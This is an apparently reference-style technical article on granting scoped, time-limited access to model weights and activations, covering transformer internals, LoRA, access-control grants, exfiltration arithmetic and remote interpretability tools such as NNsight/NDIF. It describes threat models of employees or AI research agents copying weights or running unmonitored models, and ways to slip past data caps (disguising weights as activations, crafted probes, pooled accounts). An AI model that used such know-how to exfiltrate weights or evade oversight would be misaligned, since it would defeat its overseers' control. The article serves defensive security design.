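# Scoped and time-limited access to model weights, activations and training infrastructure

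## What there is to grant access to, and why not simply share the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its abilities come from a very large file of learned numbers called the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and hardware that can load them can run and retrain the model without limit. Much research requires only a narrower operation, such as reading the numbers the model computes internally on a few thousand prompts or getting the result of one training run. Scoped access is permission for such an operation, usually for a limited time, while the weights stay with the organisation that runs the model (the provider). The provider may grant it to an outside researcher, an employee, or an AI research agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs experiments with little human involvement.

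What a provider can permit separately depends on which objects exist inside a model and how they come about.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of a transformer's computation in order. The prompt "The opposite of hot is" will serve as an example.

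Software first splits the prompt into perhaps five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of weights called the embedding matrix, and the model looks up the five rows it needs. Each row is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and it becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred this name to the older "embedding" because each layer only adds its result to what is already there.

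A layer has two parts. In the attention block, several "heads" work in parallel. Each head compares the current token with itself and all earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions, in those proportions, to the current stream. At the token "is", some head may in this way bring in information from "opposite" and "hot". The feed-forward block then works on each token alone. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple non-linear function *g*, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this to the stream *x* of a token:

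$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(X), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + g(x_{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Here *X* stands for the streams of the current and all earlier tokens. The matrices *W* are weights, which are the same for every prompt. The vectors *x* are activations, which the model computes internally while processing a given prompt. They are specific to that prompt and disappear unless software stores them.

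*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (November 2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. A researcher who reads the stream's activations at one layer, for every token of a prompt, therefore captures everything that the earlier layers pass on to the later ones.

A convenient reference model has 1 trillion parameters (individual weights) stored at 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB) in total, and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers. At the same 2 bytes per number, one residual-stream vector takes up 20 kilobytes, a hundred-millionth of the size of the weights. Real models are close to this. The open model *Kimi K2 Base* has 1 trillion parameters, 61 layers and a stream of 7,168 numbers. The newer *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers but the same stream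 width, so the weights can nearly triple without the vector growing.

After the last layer, one more weight matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream of the last token into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary (about 160,000 tokens in both Kimi models). A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Suppose the vocabulary held only "cold", "cool" and "warm", with logits 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities or logprobs, are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Each logprob is the logit minus the same constant, here 4.17, so someone with the full list of logprobs can recover the logits except for that constant. The model then draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts again.

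### One training step

Training runs the same computation and then works backwards through it. Suppose the training text continues with "cool". The loss, the number that training is meant to lower, is the negative logprob of the correct token, here 2.17. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a quantity inside the model changes. For the three logits, it is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token, which gives about 0.84, −0.89 and 0.04. A small step against the gradient raises the logit of "cool" and lowers the other two. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the calculation back through the layers to find the gradient for every weight, and the update moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Training a model from scratch repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning repeats it on an already trained model, for much less time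 and with less data.

A gradient can thus be very large or very small. The gradient of one loss with respect to all the weights of the reference model has 1 trillion entries, one for each weight. The gradient with respect to the residual stream of one token at one layer has 10,000. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common use of the small kind, in which researchers take the gradient with respect to the input vectors to see which prompt tokens a prediction is most sensitive to.

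Full fine-tuning has the same difficulty of size, since it changes every weight and its product is a second complete model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided this by freezing the original weights. Next to a frozen matrix *W₀* they placed two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and trained only those, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

*B* starts at zero, so at first the addition has no effect. If *W₀* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, and together they contain 320,000 numbers. The pair is a LoRA adapter. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model or an adapter, during or after training. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

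Hu and colleagues designed the split to save memory and storage, but it also affects access. Computing the gradients of *A* and *B* requires a machine that holds *W₀*, but that machine need not be the researcher's, and the training service Tinker relies on this. The adapter also cannot run without the full base model. The word "checkpoint" is ambiguous here, however. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual practice as eventually adding the adapter into the frozen weights, and a checkpoint saved after that merger is a complete copy of the model.

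### What a copy allows

Activations and logprobs come from one input, and an adapter is built for one task, but the weights can be used for any input and any task, including ones nobody foresaw when the provider shared them. When a model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can log each prompt, refuse some, slow down a user or close an account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without that logging or control, for as long as they keep the file. They can also train it further to remove any restraints the developer trained in.

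A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, as Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access*. Once the file is released, its owner cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. Withholding part of the information does not help much, because users then tend to know either too little to run the model at all or enough to do anything with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could find substitutes online, and anyone who did had the whole chatbot.

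Some developers accept these consequences. DeepSeek offers its V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in the Pro version, both as a download under the permissive MIT licence and through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If DeepSeek discovered a dangerous ability in V4, it could block it in the API the same day, but the downloaded copies would not change. Researchers who have the hardware to run V4 have little need for scoped access to study it. The need arises with models whose developers withhold the weights. The unauthorised removal of such weights, or of enough information to rebuild them, is called exfiltration.

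An outside researcher who intends no harm may still keep a copy of the weights on a poorly protected university server, or share it with a colleague who shares it again. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, but list theft of weights among the risks of deeper access without safeguards. They also say companies usually deal with the risk by giving evaluators little access. Most evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

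An employee knows where the weights are and what they are worth, and could sell them to a competitor or a foreign government. He could also secretly train a version that obeys him, or use the company's strongest model for purposes he would not want logged. The concern with an AI research agent is that it might have its own aims and start a model, possibly the one it runs on, where nobody monitors it. It could do this through an unrecorded process on the company's own machines, without moving the weights off the premises.

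### Least privilege and structured access

Computer security has had a rule for such cases since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs could have caused it.

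The same paper describes a way to apply the rule when a user needs something from a file but should not have the file itself. Only the programs in a "protected subsystem" can access the data, and everyone else can call those programs only at fixed entry points. In one example, a user may learn the average of the values in a file but not the individual values. For a language model, this is mediated access, in which the provider's server performs the operation and returns only the result. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that someone who requests enough statistics may work out the values behind them. They were much less hopeful about controlling what people do with information after its release, writing that few systems attempted it and that the mechanisms were incomplete. A provider that ships its weights under a strict contract relies on this kind of control.

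Shevlane applied these ideas to AI as "structured access". The developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how a user interacts with a system, both to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from evading the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The second purpose rules out sharing the weights. His early example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3, but he also proposed that academics could run interpretability tests (studies of a model's inner workings) on private models without being given the weights. One objection is that structured access concentrates power in developers, because they decide who gets access. Shevlane replies that governments could regulate those decisions or developers could hand them to others. This is a reasonable answer, but someone would still have to set up an institution to do it.

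Which operations might researchers want? Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted them into five categories:

- sampling: sending prompts and receiving text, perhaps with logits or probabilities and a choice of sampling method
- fine-tuning: further training, on example answers, with a loss of the researcher's own, or by reinforcement learning (training on rewards)
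- inspecting: reading parameters, activations, gradients or the residual stream
- modifying: changing any of the model's internals, in some cases while it runs
- information about the model and its data: training data, checkpoints from earlier in training, related models of other sizes, details of the architecture

These categories are based on what researchers do and reveal little about risk. "Inspecting" covers both looking at one activation and looking at the weights themselves. Two remarks that Bucknall and Trager make in passing are more useful for dividing up access. A researcher can set part of a model to zero and watch the effect without seeing the original values. A researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from activations, without seeing the activations. In both cases the server does the computation, and the values never leave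 it.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for evaluators: black-box (prompts and outputs), grey-box (some internals, such as logprobs) and white-box, which they describe as full access, with activations, gradients and fine-tuning. They note that an API can offer some white-box tools without giving evaluators the parameters directly, although "full" suggests that evaluators have the model itself.

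A grant is a single permission of this kind, specifying who may perform which operation on which resource, what the operation returns, how often it may be performed, and when the permission expires. For example, a grant might allow a researcher to read the residual stream at layer 40 for 10,000 of her own prompts until Friday. Permission to "use the model" would leave nearly all of these terms open.

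### Scripts beside the weights

Access is usually much looser inside AI companies. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model writes a script and runs it on machines that have access to the weights. The script loads the weights into memory and then does whatever the researcher programmed it to do. This is very convenient for research because the researcher can change any line of the training procedure and inspect any value it computes.

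It also means that a script with permission to compute a loss has permission to save the weights under another file name. Size gives some protection, because 2 TB is a lot to move unnoticed. But machine-learning research produces big files all the time, and a patient thief could split the copy into fragments and take them out one by one. The script's author can normally see the model's architecture too, and can generate text from the model without going through the company's logged service. A job that may produce only an adapter of some tens of megabytes can therefore read, copy and alter everything, which is more access than the 1975 rule allows.

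In 2025, an AI safety researcher published an informed guess that about 90% of researchers at frontier AI developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it with scripts on machines that can access the weights. The figure isn't based on a headcount, and practice may have changed since. If it is roughly right, the number of people who could copy a frontier model grows with the research staff, and AI agents that take over writing these scripts get the same access.

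## What makes a unit of access enforceable

A provider that wants to let someone fine-tune a model without letting them copy its weights needs access terms that a computer can check at every request.

### The parts of a grant

Computer security already has a vocabulary for such terms. *Assessment of Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2006), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines a permission as a combination of an object and an operation. Reading a file and deleting it therefore require separate permissions, as do reading two different files. The "subject" is the person, process or device that acts. Permissions can also be limited by time. For example, a bank employee may be allowed to act as a teller only during banking hours.

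A grant for model research also specifies the permitted inputs, what the operation returns, and how often it may run, for a total of seven parts. The two grants below differ only in what the operation returns.

| Part | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | one named researcher | same |
| Resource | the reference model, one fixed version | same |
| Operation | run a prompt and compute the residual stream at layer 40 | same |
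| Permitted inputs | her own prompts, up to 1,000 tokens each | same |
| Returned outputs | the last token's raw vector (10,000 numbers) | one probe score computed from that vector |
| Budget | 10,000 prompts | same |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | same |

A simple probe multiplies each of the 10,000 numbers in the activation *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Suppose the score *s* indicates whether the model internally represents a prompt as a test. Under Grant A, the researcher keeps 200 MB of activations, and a year later she can still train new probes on them for properties she has not thought of yet. Under Grant B, she keeps 10,000 scores. At 2 bytes each, they total 20 KB, the size of one raw vector, and they measure only one property. Grant B is enough if she already knows what she is looking for, but it is close to useless if she is exploring.

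Work on AI agents has arrived at similar lists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover the arguments of each call and the amount of data returned, as well as the choice of tool. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that compares every call with a written grant. Their example grant for a bank transfer specifies the action and the resource, lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. It also requires the payee to come from a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, and not just from a document the agent has read. They tested the checkpoint on two benchmarks with about 2,000 simulated attacks, in which planted text tries to redirect the agent, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4. The benchmarks cover tasks such as banking and travel, so they test the method of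 checking grants but provide little evidence about protecting model weights.

An AgentCap grant also has a field for the agent's intent, but the agent fills it in itself, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the entry as evidence of good behaviour. Purpose is missing from the seven parts above for the same reason. A server can count prompts and check whether a date has passed, but it cannot check why someone wants an activation or what they will do with it afterwards.

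### Three tests

A grant can specify all seven parts and still be impossible to enforce. "Read the weights file once, before Friday" is an example. The following three tests are this reference's own tool and come from no standard:

- Copy test: does the provider's server perform the operation, or does the holder receive a copy of the protected object?
- Size test: how much information about the protected object leaves with each call, compared with the object's size?
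- Sum test: do permitted calls add up to something that the provider did not permit?

The copy test comes first because most of the other terms become irrelevant once someone has a copy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the loss of control over shared information the "copy problem". It also describes a "bundling problem", as when someone shows a driver's licence to prove her age and reveals everything else on the card. A weights file is an extreme case, since a researcher who needs only a result from layer 40 receives the whole model. If a server runs the model instead, it can return that result alone. The expiry date also becomes enforceable, because every later request has to go through the server.

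Whether Grant A passes the copy test depends on which object the provider wants to protect. It passes for the weights, which stay on the server, but fails for the activations, because the researcher keeps those and can pass them on.

By the size test, one raw vector reveals very little about the weights, since it holds only 20 KB and much of that reflects the prompt. How much of the weights someone could reconstruct from many such vectors is a separate question. But 20 KB is enough to reveal a small secret. For example, a provider may want to hide the model's architecture, and the length of a single raw vector reveals the width of the residual stream. No practical limit on data volume protects a secret that fits into a few sentences, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that the techniques behind a model can leak through a conversation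 or a visible screen.

The sum test catches grants that look harmless one call at a time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of code that returns a single weight by its position in the file. On the reference model, each call would release 2 bytes, a trillionth of the total. A trillion calls would release the whole model, which would take less than 12 days at a million calls per second. A limit of 10,000 calls would cap the release at 20 KB.

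Grant B has a similar weakness if the researcher may supply her own probe. She could set the first weight in *w* to 1, and all the others and *b* to 0, so that the score is the first number of the activation. With 10,000 such probes on the same prompt, one for each number, she would recover the complete vector and use up her budget. With a larger budget, she could turn Grant B into Grant A. The provider can prevent this by fixing the probe in advance or by limiting how many probes she may run on one prompt.

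Calls can also add up across grants. In AgentCap, whoever writes the policy can list groups of permissions that an agent may not hold together in one session. A program checks the policy before deployment and reports, for instance, that an agent could have permission both to read sensitive data and to send messages outside. This works within a session but would not stop two researchers from pooling results that each obtained properly, so a provider worried about collusion has to keep a count for the model as well as for each person. A budget also limits nothing if a retry or a new session resets it. The design in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) avoids this by keeping one lasting record for each approved action and returning that record when the request is repeated.

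### How large activations get

One million residual-stream vectors from the reference model, enough to train a probe, take up 20 GB, or 1% of the size of the weights. Some interpretability methods, especially training sparse autoencoders, need far more vectors.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks an activation down into parts a person may be able to interpret. It relies on the idea that many activations are sums of a few meaningful directions out of a very large number of possible ones. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 of these networks on Google's Gemma 2 models. Each computes

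$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function *f* maps the activation *x* to a much longer list of numbers, *f(x)*, nearly all of them zero. The function σ sets small values to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction, and *f(x)* determines how much of each direction to add to rebuild the activation as *x̂*. Training lowers the sum of the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* and a penalty for each nonzero entry of *f(x)*.

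This takes a lot of text, partly because some directions are rarely active. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a direction has to stay inactive for five million tokens before the training procedure tries to revive it. That work used one billion tokens. *SAEBench* (2025), which compares types of sparse autoencoder, used 500 million, and so did *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion. With one vector per token, the reference model gives these sizes:

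| Object | Size | Compared with the 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | 20 KB | one hundred-millionth |
| 1 million vectors | 20 GB | 1% |
| 100 million vectors | 2 TB | the same |
| 500 million vectors | 10 TB | 5 times |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 500 GB | a quarter |
| One sparse autoencoder with 131,072 directions | about 5 GB | about 0.3% |

The activations for an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one layer are thus five times as large as the whole model. The ratio is higher for smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes (110 TB) to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one location in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, at 4 bytes per number, while the model's weights would fit into 18 GB at 2 bytes each. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations in total, because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most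 a tenth as much as computing them again.

The row for compressed weights matters because a thief does not need the full 2 TB. Models still work reasonably well at 4 bits per weight, and RAND advises companies to assume this size when they set limits. This is realistic, since the 4-bit release of Kimi-K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, takes up about 595 GB according to *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). RAND recommends a further safety margin by treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. For the reference model that means 200 GB, or 10 million residual-stream vectors.

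A cap on outgoing data cannot by itself both let a researcher export 500 million activation vectors and stop a thief from taking the model, because a cap that high also lets the thief take 20 compressed copies. RAND's example for a server on which users run their own code is a cap of 1% of the weights per year. That would stop the thief but limit the researcher to one million vectors a year, or 250,000 if the provider counts the weights at 4 bits. Inspecting the files may not help either, since weights and activations are both long lists of numbers, and a thief who writes the export code can encrypt the weights or store them in the format of activations.

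Individual quotas also have to be low enough when added together. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive 1 GB of output a month, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. At that rate, a thief using one account would need about 42 years to extract the compressed reference model. Fifty account holders working together, or one attacker who controls all fifty accounts, would need ten months.

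The better solution is to leave the activations with the provider. The researcher sends in 500 million tokens of text, about 1 GB at the 2 bytes per token that *Llama Scope* (2024) gives. The provider computes the activations, trains the sparse autoencoder on its own machines and returns the finished network of about 5 GB. This does not require 10 TB of disk space, because the provider can generate activations as needed and discard them after use, as *Llama Scope* did. If the provider does store them, the machine that trains the autoencoder needs access to the activations but not to the weights. The researcher can't examine raw vectors on her own computer, which is a real loss, but a small additional grant of access to a few thousand of them would make up for much of it.

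### Raw weights, a read-only file and a cluster login

A download of the weights fails the copy test because a single call transfers all of them. The holder never needs to make another request, so a budget or an expiry date has nothing left to restrict.

A read-only mount looks safer. It makes the weights file appear on a researcher's machine as if it were stored there, and the operating system lets programs open the file but not change it. This restriction is useful for many files, such as a bank's ledger, where it stops readers from crediting money to their own account. Read-only access to weights likewise prevents a researcher from damaging the shared file or planting a hidden behaviour in it.

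It does very little against theft, because a model is valuable to whoever can read it. A program has to read the weights into memory to run the model, and a program that steals them makes the same kind of read requests before writing the data somewhere else, so the file system cannot distinguish between the two. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe the general problem with two users, Ann and Bob. If Ann lets Bob read her file, he can copy the contents into a file of his own and give others access to the copy without Ann knowing. RAND's third of five security levels, which aims to stop criminal groups and malicious employees, therefore rules out direct read access even for authorised users. Mounting only part of the file may not be safe either. RAND warns that as little as a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in some model designs.

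A login to the computing cluster is harder to judge by the copy test. The provider's own machines do all the work, but the holder chooses the program they run, and that program can copy the weights. The login itself doesn't limit how much data leaves the machine, either per call or in total. It is enforceable only if something outside the holder's control, such as an egress limit, restricts what can leave.

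RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, and so fits none of the alternatives it recommends. RAND judges that most uses of a model do not require such flexible read access.

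## Reading and changing activations on a remote model

Most interpretability software runs inside the same program as the model and relies on hooks, which are small functions that a researcher attaches to individual layers. Each time a layer runs, PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, passes the layer's output to the hook, which can store or replace it. The program containing the hook has also loaded the model's weights, even if the researcher has no interest in them.

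*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that let researchers run experiments on a model hosted elsewhere. A researcher writes the experiment on her own computer using NNsight, a Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs it on a model it has already loaded. NDIF runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and its page *The Fabric* describes the service as free for research and education users who have a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF hosts open models, so its users could in principle download the weights, but they usually lack the hardware to run them.

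### One experiment, step by step

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The prompt is "The truth is the", and by changing three numbers inside the model they make it continue with "lie". Slightly simplified, the code is:

```python
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    layer16.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
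    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The `with` line opens a tracing context. NNsight records the two indented lines instead of running them immediately. It uses stand-in objects for values that do not exist yet, and does nothing more until the block ends.

`down_proj` is Llama's name for the second matrix of the feed-forward block, *W*<sub>out</sub> in the formula for a layer given earlier. Its input is a vector *a*, whose entries researchers call neurons. The first indented line sets three neurons to 10 at the last token. Each neuron is multiplied by its own row *w<sub>i</sub>* of *W*<sub>out</sub>, so the residual stream changes by

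$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (10 - a_i)\, w_i$$

The edit shifts the stream along three fixed directions, and all later layers compute with the altered stream. Anyone who reads the stream with and without the edit learns a combination of three rows of weights. The second indented line requests the logits at the end.

When the block closes, NNsight has recorded every operation and which results each one needs in an intervention graph. The model's own computation is a graph of the same kind, and getters and setters connect the two. A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to the model. In the example, a getter fetches the input of `down_proj`, the experiment overwrites three entries, and a setter returns the altered vector. Another getter fetches the logits.

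The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For instance, a researcher cannot read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has to finish first. She would need two runs, which NNsight can bundle into one request so that the intermediate value never leaves the server. The formal condition in the paper is stricter. Read literally, it would forbid reading anything downstream of an edit. The three-neuron example does exactly that, so the intended condition must be the absence of cycles.

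NNsight then converts the graph into a text format and sends it to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for the requested model. If the model is spread over several graphics processors (GPUs), each GPU receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights. As the model runs, the server pauses at each layer the graph is connected to and carries out that part of the experiment, first assembling the complete vector from its slices if necessary. The server deletes each value as soon as no remaining operation needs it. Calling `.save()` on a value prevents its deletion, and after the run the researcher's computer downloads only the saved values.

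Even this small experiment returns more data than it needs to. The server sends the researcher the logits for every prompt token, and her own computer then picks the highest one for the last token. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the logits take up 320 KB per prompt token. If she had put the selection inside the tracing context, the server would have returned only a single token ID. NDIF lets the user decide what to return, but a provider with secret weights would want to set this in the access grant.

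NNsight also shows its users the model's architecture. The library builds a placeholder version of the model on their computers, with the names and shapes of all the parts but no weights, so that they can refer to parts such as `layer16.down_proj`. Users can test an experiment on this placeholder before they submit it. Revealing the architecture is harmless for an open model, but if the design is secret, the provider would have to offer a short list of neutral names, such as "residual stream, position 12", and check the requests itself.

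### Where the researcher's code runs

NDIF had two predecessors that handled this differently. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described Garçon, Anthropic's internal interpretability tool, in a note that accompanied *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A researcher starts a Garçon server for a model and connects to it from a notebook. She can attach any Python function to the model's named "probe points", where it receives the activation and may return a changed one. Garçon packages the function, sends it to the server and runs it there.

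Elhage and colleagues wanted this freedom mainly for speed. One task was to find the text that activates each neuron most strongly. The function on the server kept a top-10 list for every neuron and updated it as potentially millions of examples passed through the model. Sending all the activations to the researcher would have been orders of magnitude slower.

Garçon does not protect the weights, and Elhage and colleagues did not intend it to. Users can fetch any weight matrix by name with one command, and the researchers could download the weights from storage anyway. Elhage and colleagues write that several users can share a Garçon server because it stores each connection's results separately. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that arbitrary code makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model in memory. Both can be right, because colleagues who trust each other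 can share a server that would be unsafe for strangers.

Petals, by contrast, keeps the researcher's code on her own machine. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) built it so that volunteers could jointly run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second on consumer graphics cards. Each volunteer's server holds a few consecutive layers. The researcher's computer converts the prompt into vectors, sends them to the first server and receives vectors back. To change something between two layers, she has the activations sent to her, edits them with whatever code she likes, and sends them on to the next server.

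Petals servers never execute a stranger's code, which is an advantage, but the raw activations leave the server at every intervention. For the reference model and a 1,000-token prompt, this transfers 20 MB in each direction. The user also needs the embedding matrix, which for BLOOM contains 3.6 billion parameters, about 2% of the model. Volunteers hold the rest of the weights between them, so the current arrangement makes sense only for an open model.

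NDIF, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it, runs experiments where the model is hosted, as Garçon does, but restricts what they can do. The server blocks direct access to the parameters and runs only operations on an approved list. These limits are meant to let many people share one loaded model, since a weight overwritten by one user would change everyone else's results. A user who wants to test a different weight has to imitate the change by editing activations.

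| | Garçon | Petals | NDIF in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the experiment runs | beside the model | on the user's machine | beside the model |
| What it may contain | any Python code | any code | listed operations |
| What leaves the server | whatever the user requests | raw activations | whatever the user saves |
| Weights available to the user | all | the embeddings | none directly |

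Keeping weights secret is a different aim from keeping users apart, though some of the same restrictions serve both. The permitted list stops a user from saving a weight matrix, but it does not limit how many activations she saves. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) mentions limits on outgoing data only as something NDIF would add for closed models. Bau would set them so low that stealing the weights would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years. He thinks this is achievable because researchers can do most of their computation on the server and download very little. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also consider it technically feasible for companies to offer such an interface to their own models, and encourage them to try.

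### What remote execution costs

Remote execution would be of little use if it were much slower than working on one's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of NDIF with that of a computer of the same type on which the researcher loads the model herself. They tested both with activation patching, a common experiment in which the researcher copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's and observes how the output changes. They used batches of 32 prompts.

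Larger models take longer to load, but NDIF users do not have to wait because the model is already in memory. For a 66-billion-parameter model, preparation took 24 seconds on the researcher's own machine and 0.4 seconds through NDIF. For Llama-3.1-70B, the times were 44 and 0.7 seconds. The experiment itself took longer remotely, with a delay of 0.3 to 0.9 seconds across models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters and no clear relation to size.

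By these figures, NDIF is faster than a local machine only for short sessions. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF starts about 23 seconds sooner but takes 0.85 seconds longer on each run, so a researcher with her own machine catches up after 27 runs. With Llama-3.1-70B, she catches up after about 114. But most researchers do not have a machine with four H100s, the GPUs used in this test, and could not run the experiment without NDIF, so for them the small delay matters little.

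Waiting for other users' requests can add more delay than the network. NDIF processed requests one by one at the time, and when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users, the typical response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

In a comparison on the same hardware, over a connection of about 60 MB per second, NDIF and a private installation of Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text processing. NDIF was much faster for activation patching, because Petals had to send activations to the user and back while NDIF returned only a final number. The gap would be wider with a bigger model. At that connection speed, sending one layer's activations from the reference model for a batch of 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 11 seconds in each direction.

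### The software at the end of 2026

NDIF no longer seems to work quite as the original paper describes. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight, from November 2026, still has the tracing context, `.save()` and `remote=True`, so the three-neuron experiment would look almost the same. But the researcher now writes "ordinary Python" that runs in step with the model and receives the real activations as they appear. She must write her instructions in the order the model reaches the layers, which serves the same purpose as the old ban on cycles.

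NDIF says version 0.1.3 of its server, also from November 2026, runs code that users submit. It mentions no intervention graph or list of permitted operations, and the server relies on distinguishing trusted from untrusted requests. Code from a trusted request runs inside the model's own process, next to the weights. Code from an untrusted request can run in a separate process created for that request alone, but only if the operator has installed this option, which two of the three standard ways to install NDIF leave out. Even then, the developers warn that this is "process separation, not a security boundary".

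An NDIF server set up without user accounts treats every user as trusted by default. That is reasonable for a researcher who runs NDIF for herself, and the developers tell operators to change the default before anyone else can reach the server. But a company that used the unchanged software to serve a secret model would give every user roughly the same access as a cluster login, and in this respect NDIF has become more like Garçon.

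Other tools from 2026 let users run common experiments without submitting code. They build on vLLM, an open-source inference server that runs a model efficiently for many users at once. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets users read and change activations in vLLM through a configuration file. Users specify which layers or attention heads to target, which tokens to record and, if they want to change activations, which vector to add and how strongly. In one example, the file lists 41 attention heads of an IBM model. The software records how strongly these heads attend to the original instruction and turns this into one score per prompt. A low score suggests a prompt injection, an attack in which planted text is meant to override the instruction.

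Such a file is easier for a provider to check than a program because it contains only names and numbers. But the software doesn't enforce a grant by itself. Users can override the steering settings in individual requests, and the software can return the recorded activations with the generated text, before they have been processed into a score. To release only the score, a provider would have to lock the settings and compute the score on its own side.

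Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, and it requires very little from the server. In *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, the hook inside vLLM stores only the vector and a schedule for adding it, and changes no weights. For the reference model, the researcher would upload 20 KB and a few settings.

*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, August 2026) announced the engine behind Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of open models. interp-engine also runs on vLLM by default and lets users read or write activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names in every model architecture. A provider could use such names as the "resource" part of a grant. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers, a standard library for running open models. The speed matters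 for access as well as convenience because companies already run their models on inference servers like vLLM, and reading activations there spares them a second, slower installation with its own copy of the weights.

### Raw vectors, scores and averages

How much a researcher can do depends more on what the server returns than on the tool. The table shows the size of the returned data for the reference model when a grant covers 10,000 prompts and one layer. It assumes 100 active sparse autoencoder features per prompt and 40,000 neurons in the layer.

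| What comes back | Total size | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The last token's raw vector for each prompt | 200 MB | open-ended exploration, training new probes later |
| All active feature values for each prompt | 6 MB | finding out which concepts a prompt activates |
| One probe score or patching result for each prompt | 20 KB | testing a hypothesis, monitoring, locating where the model uses a fact |
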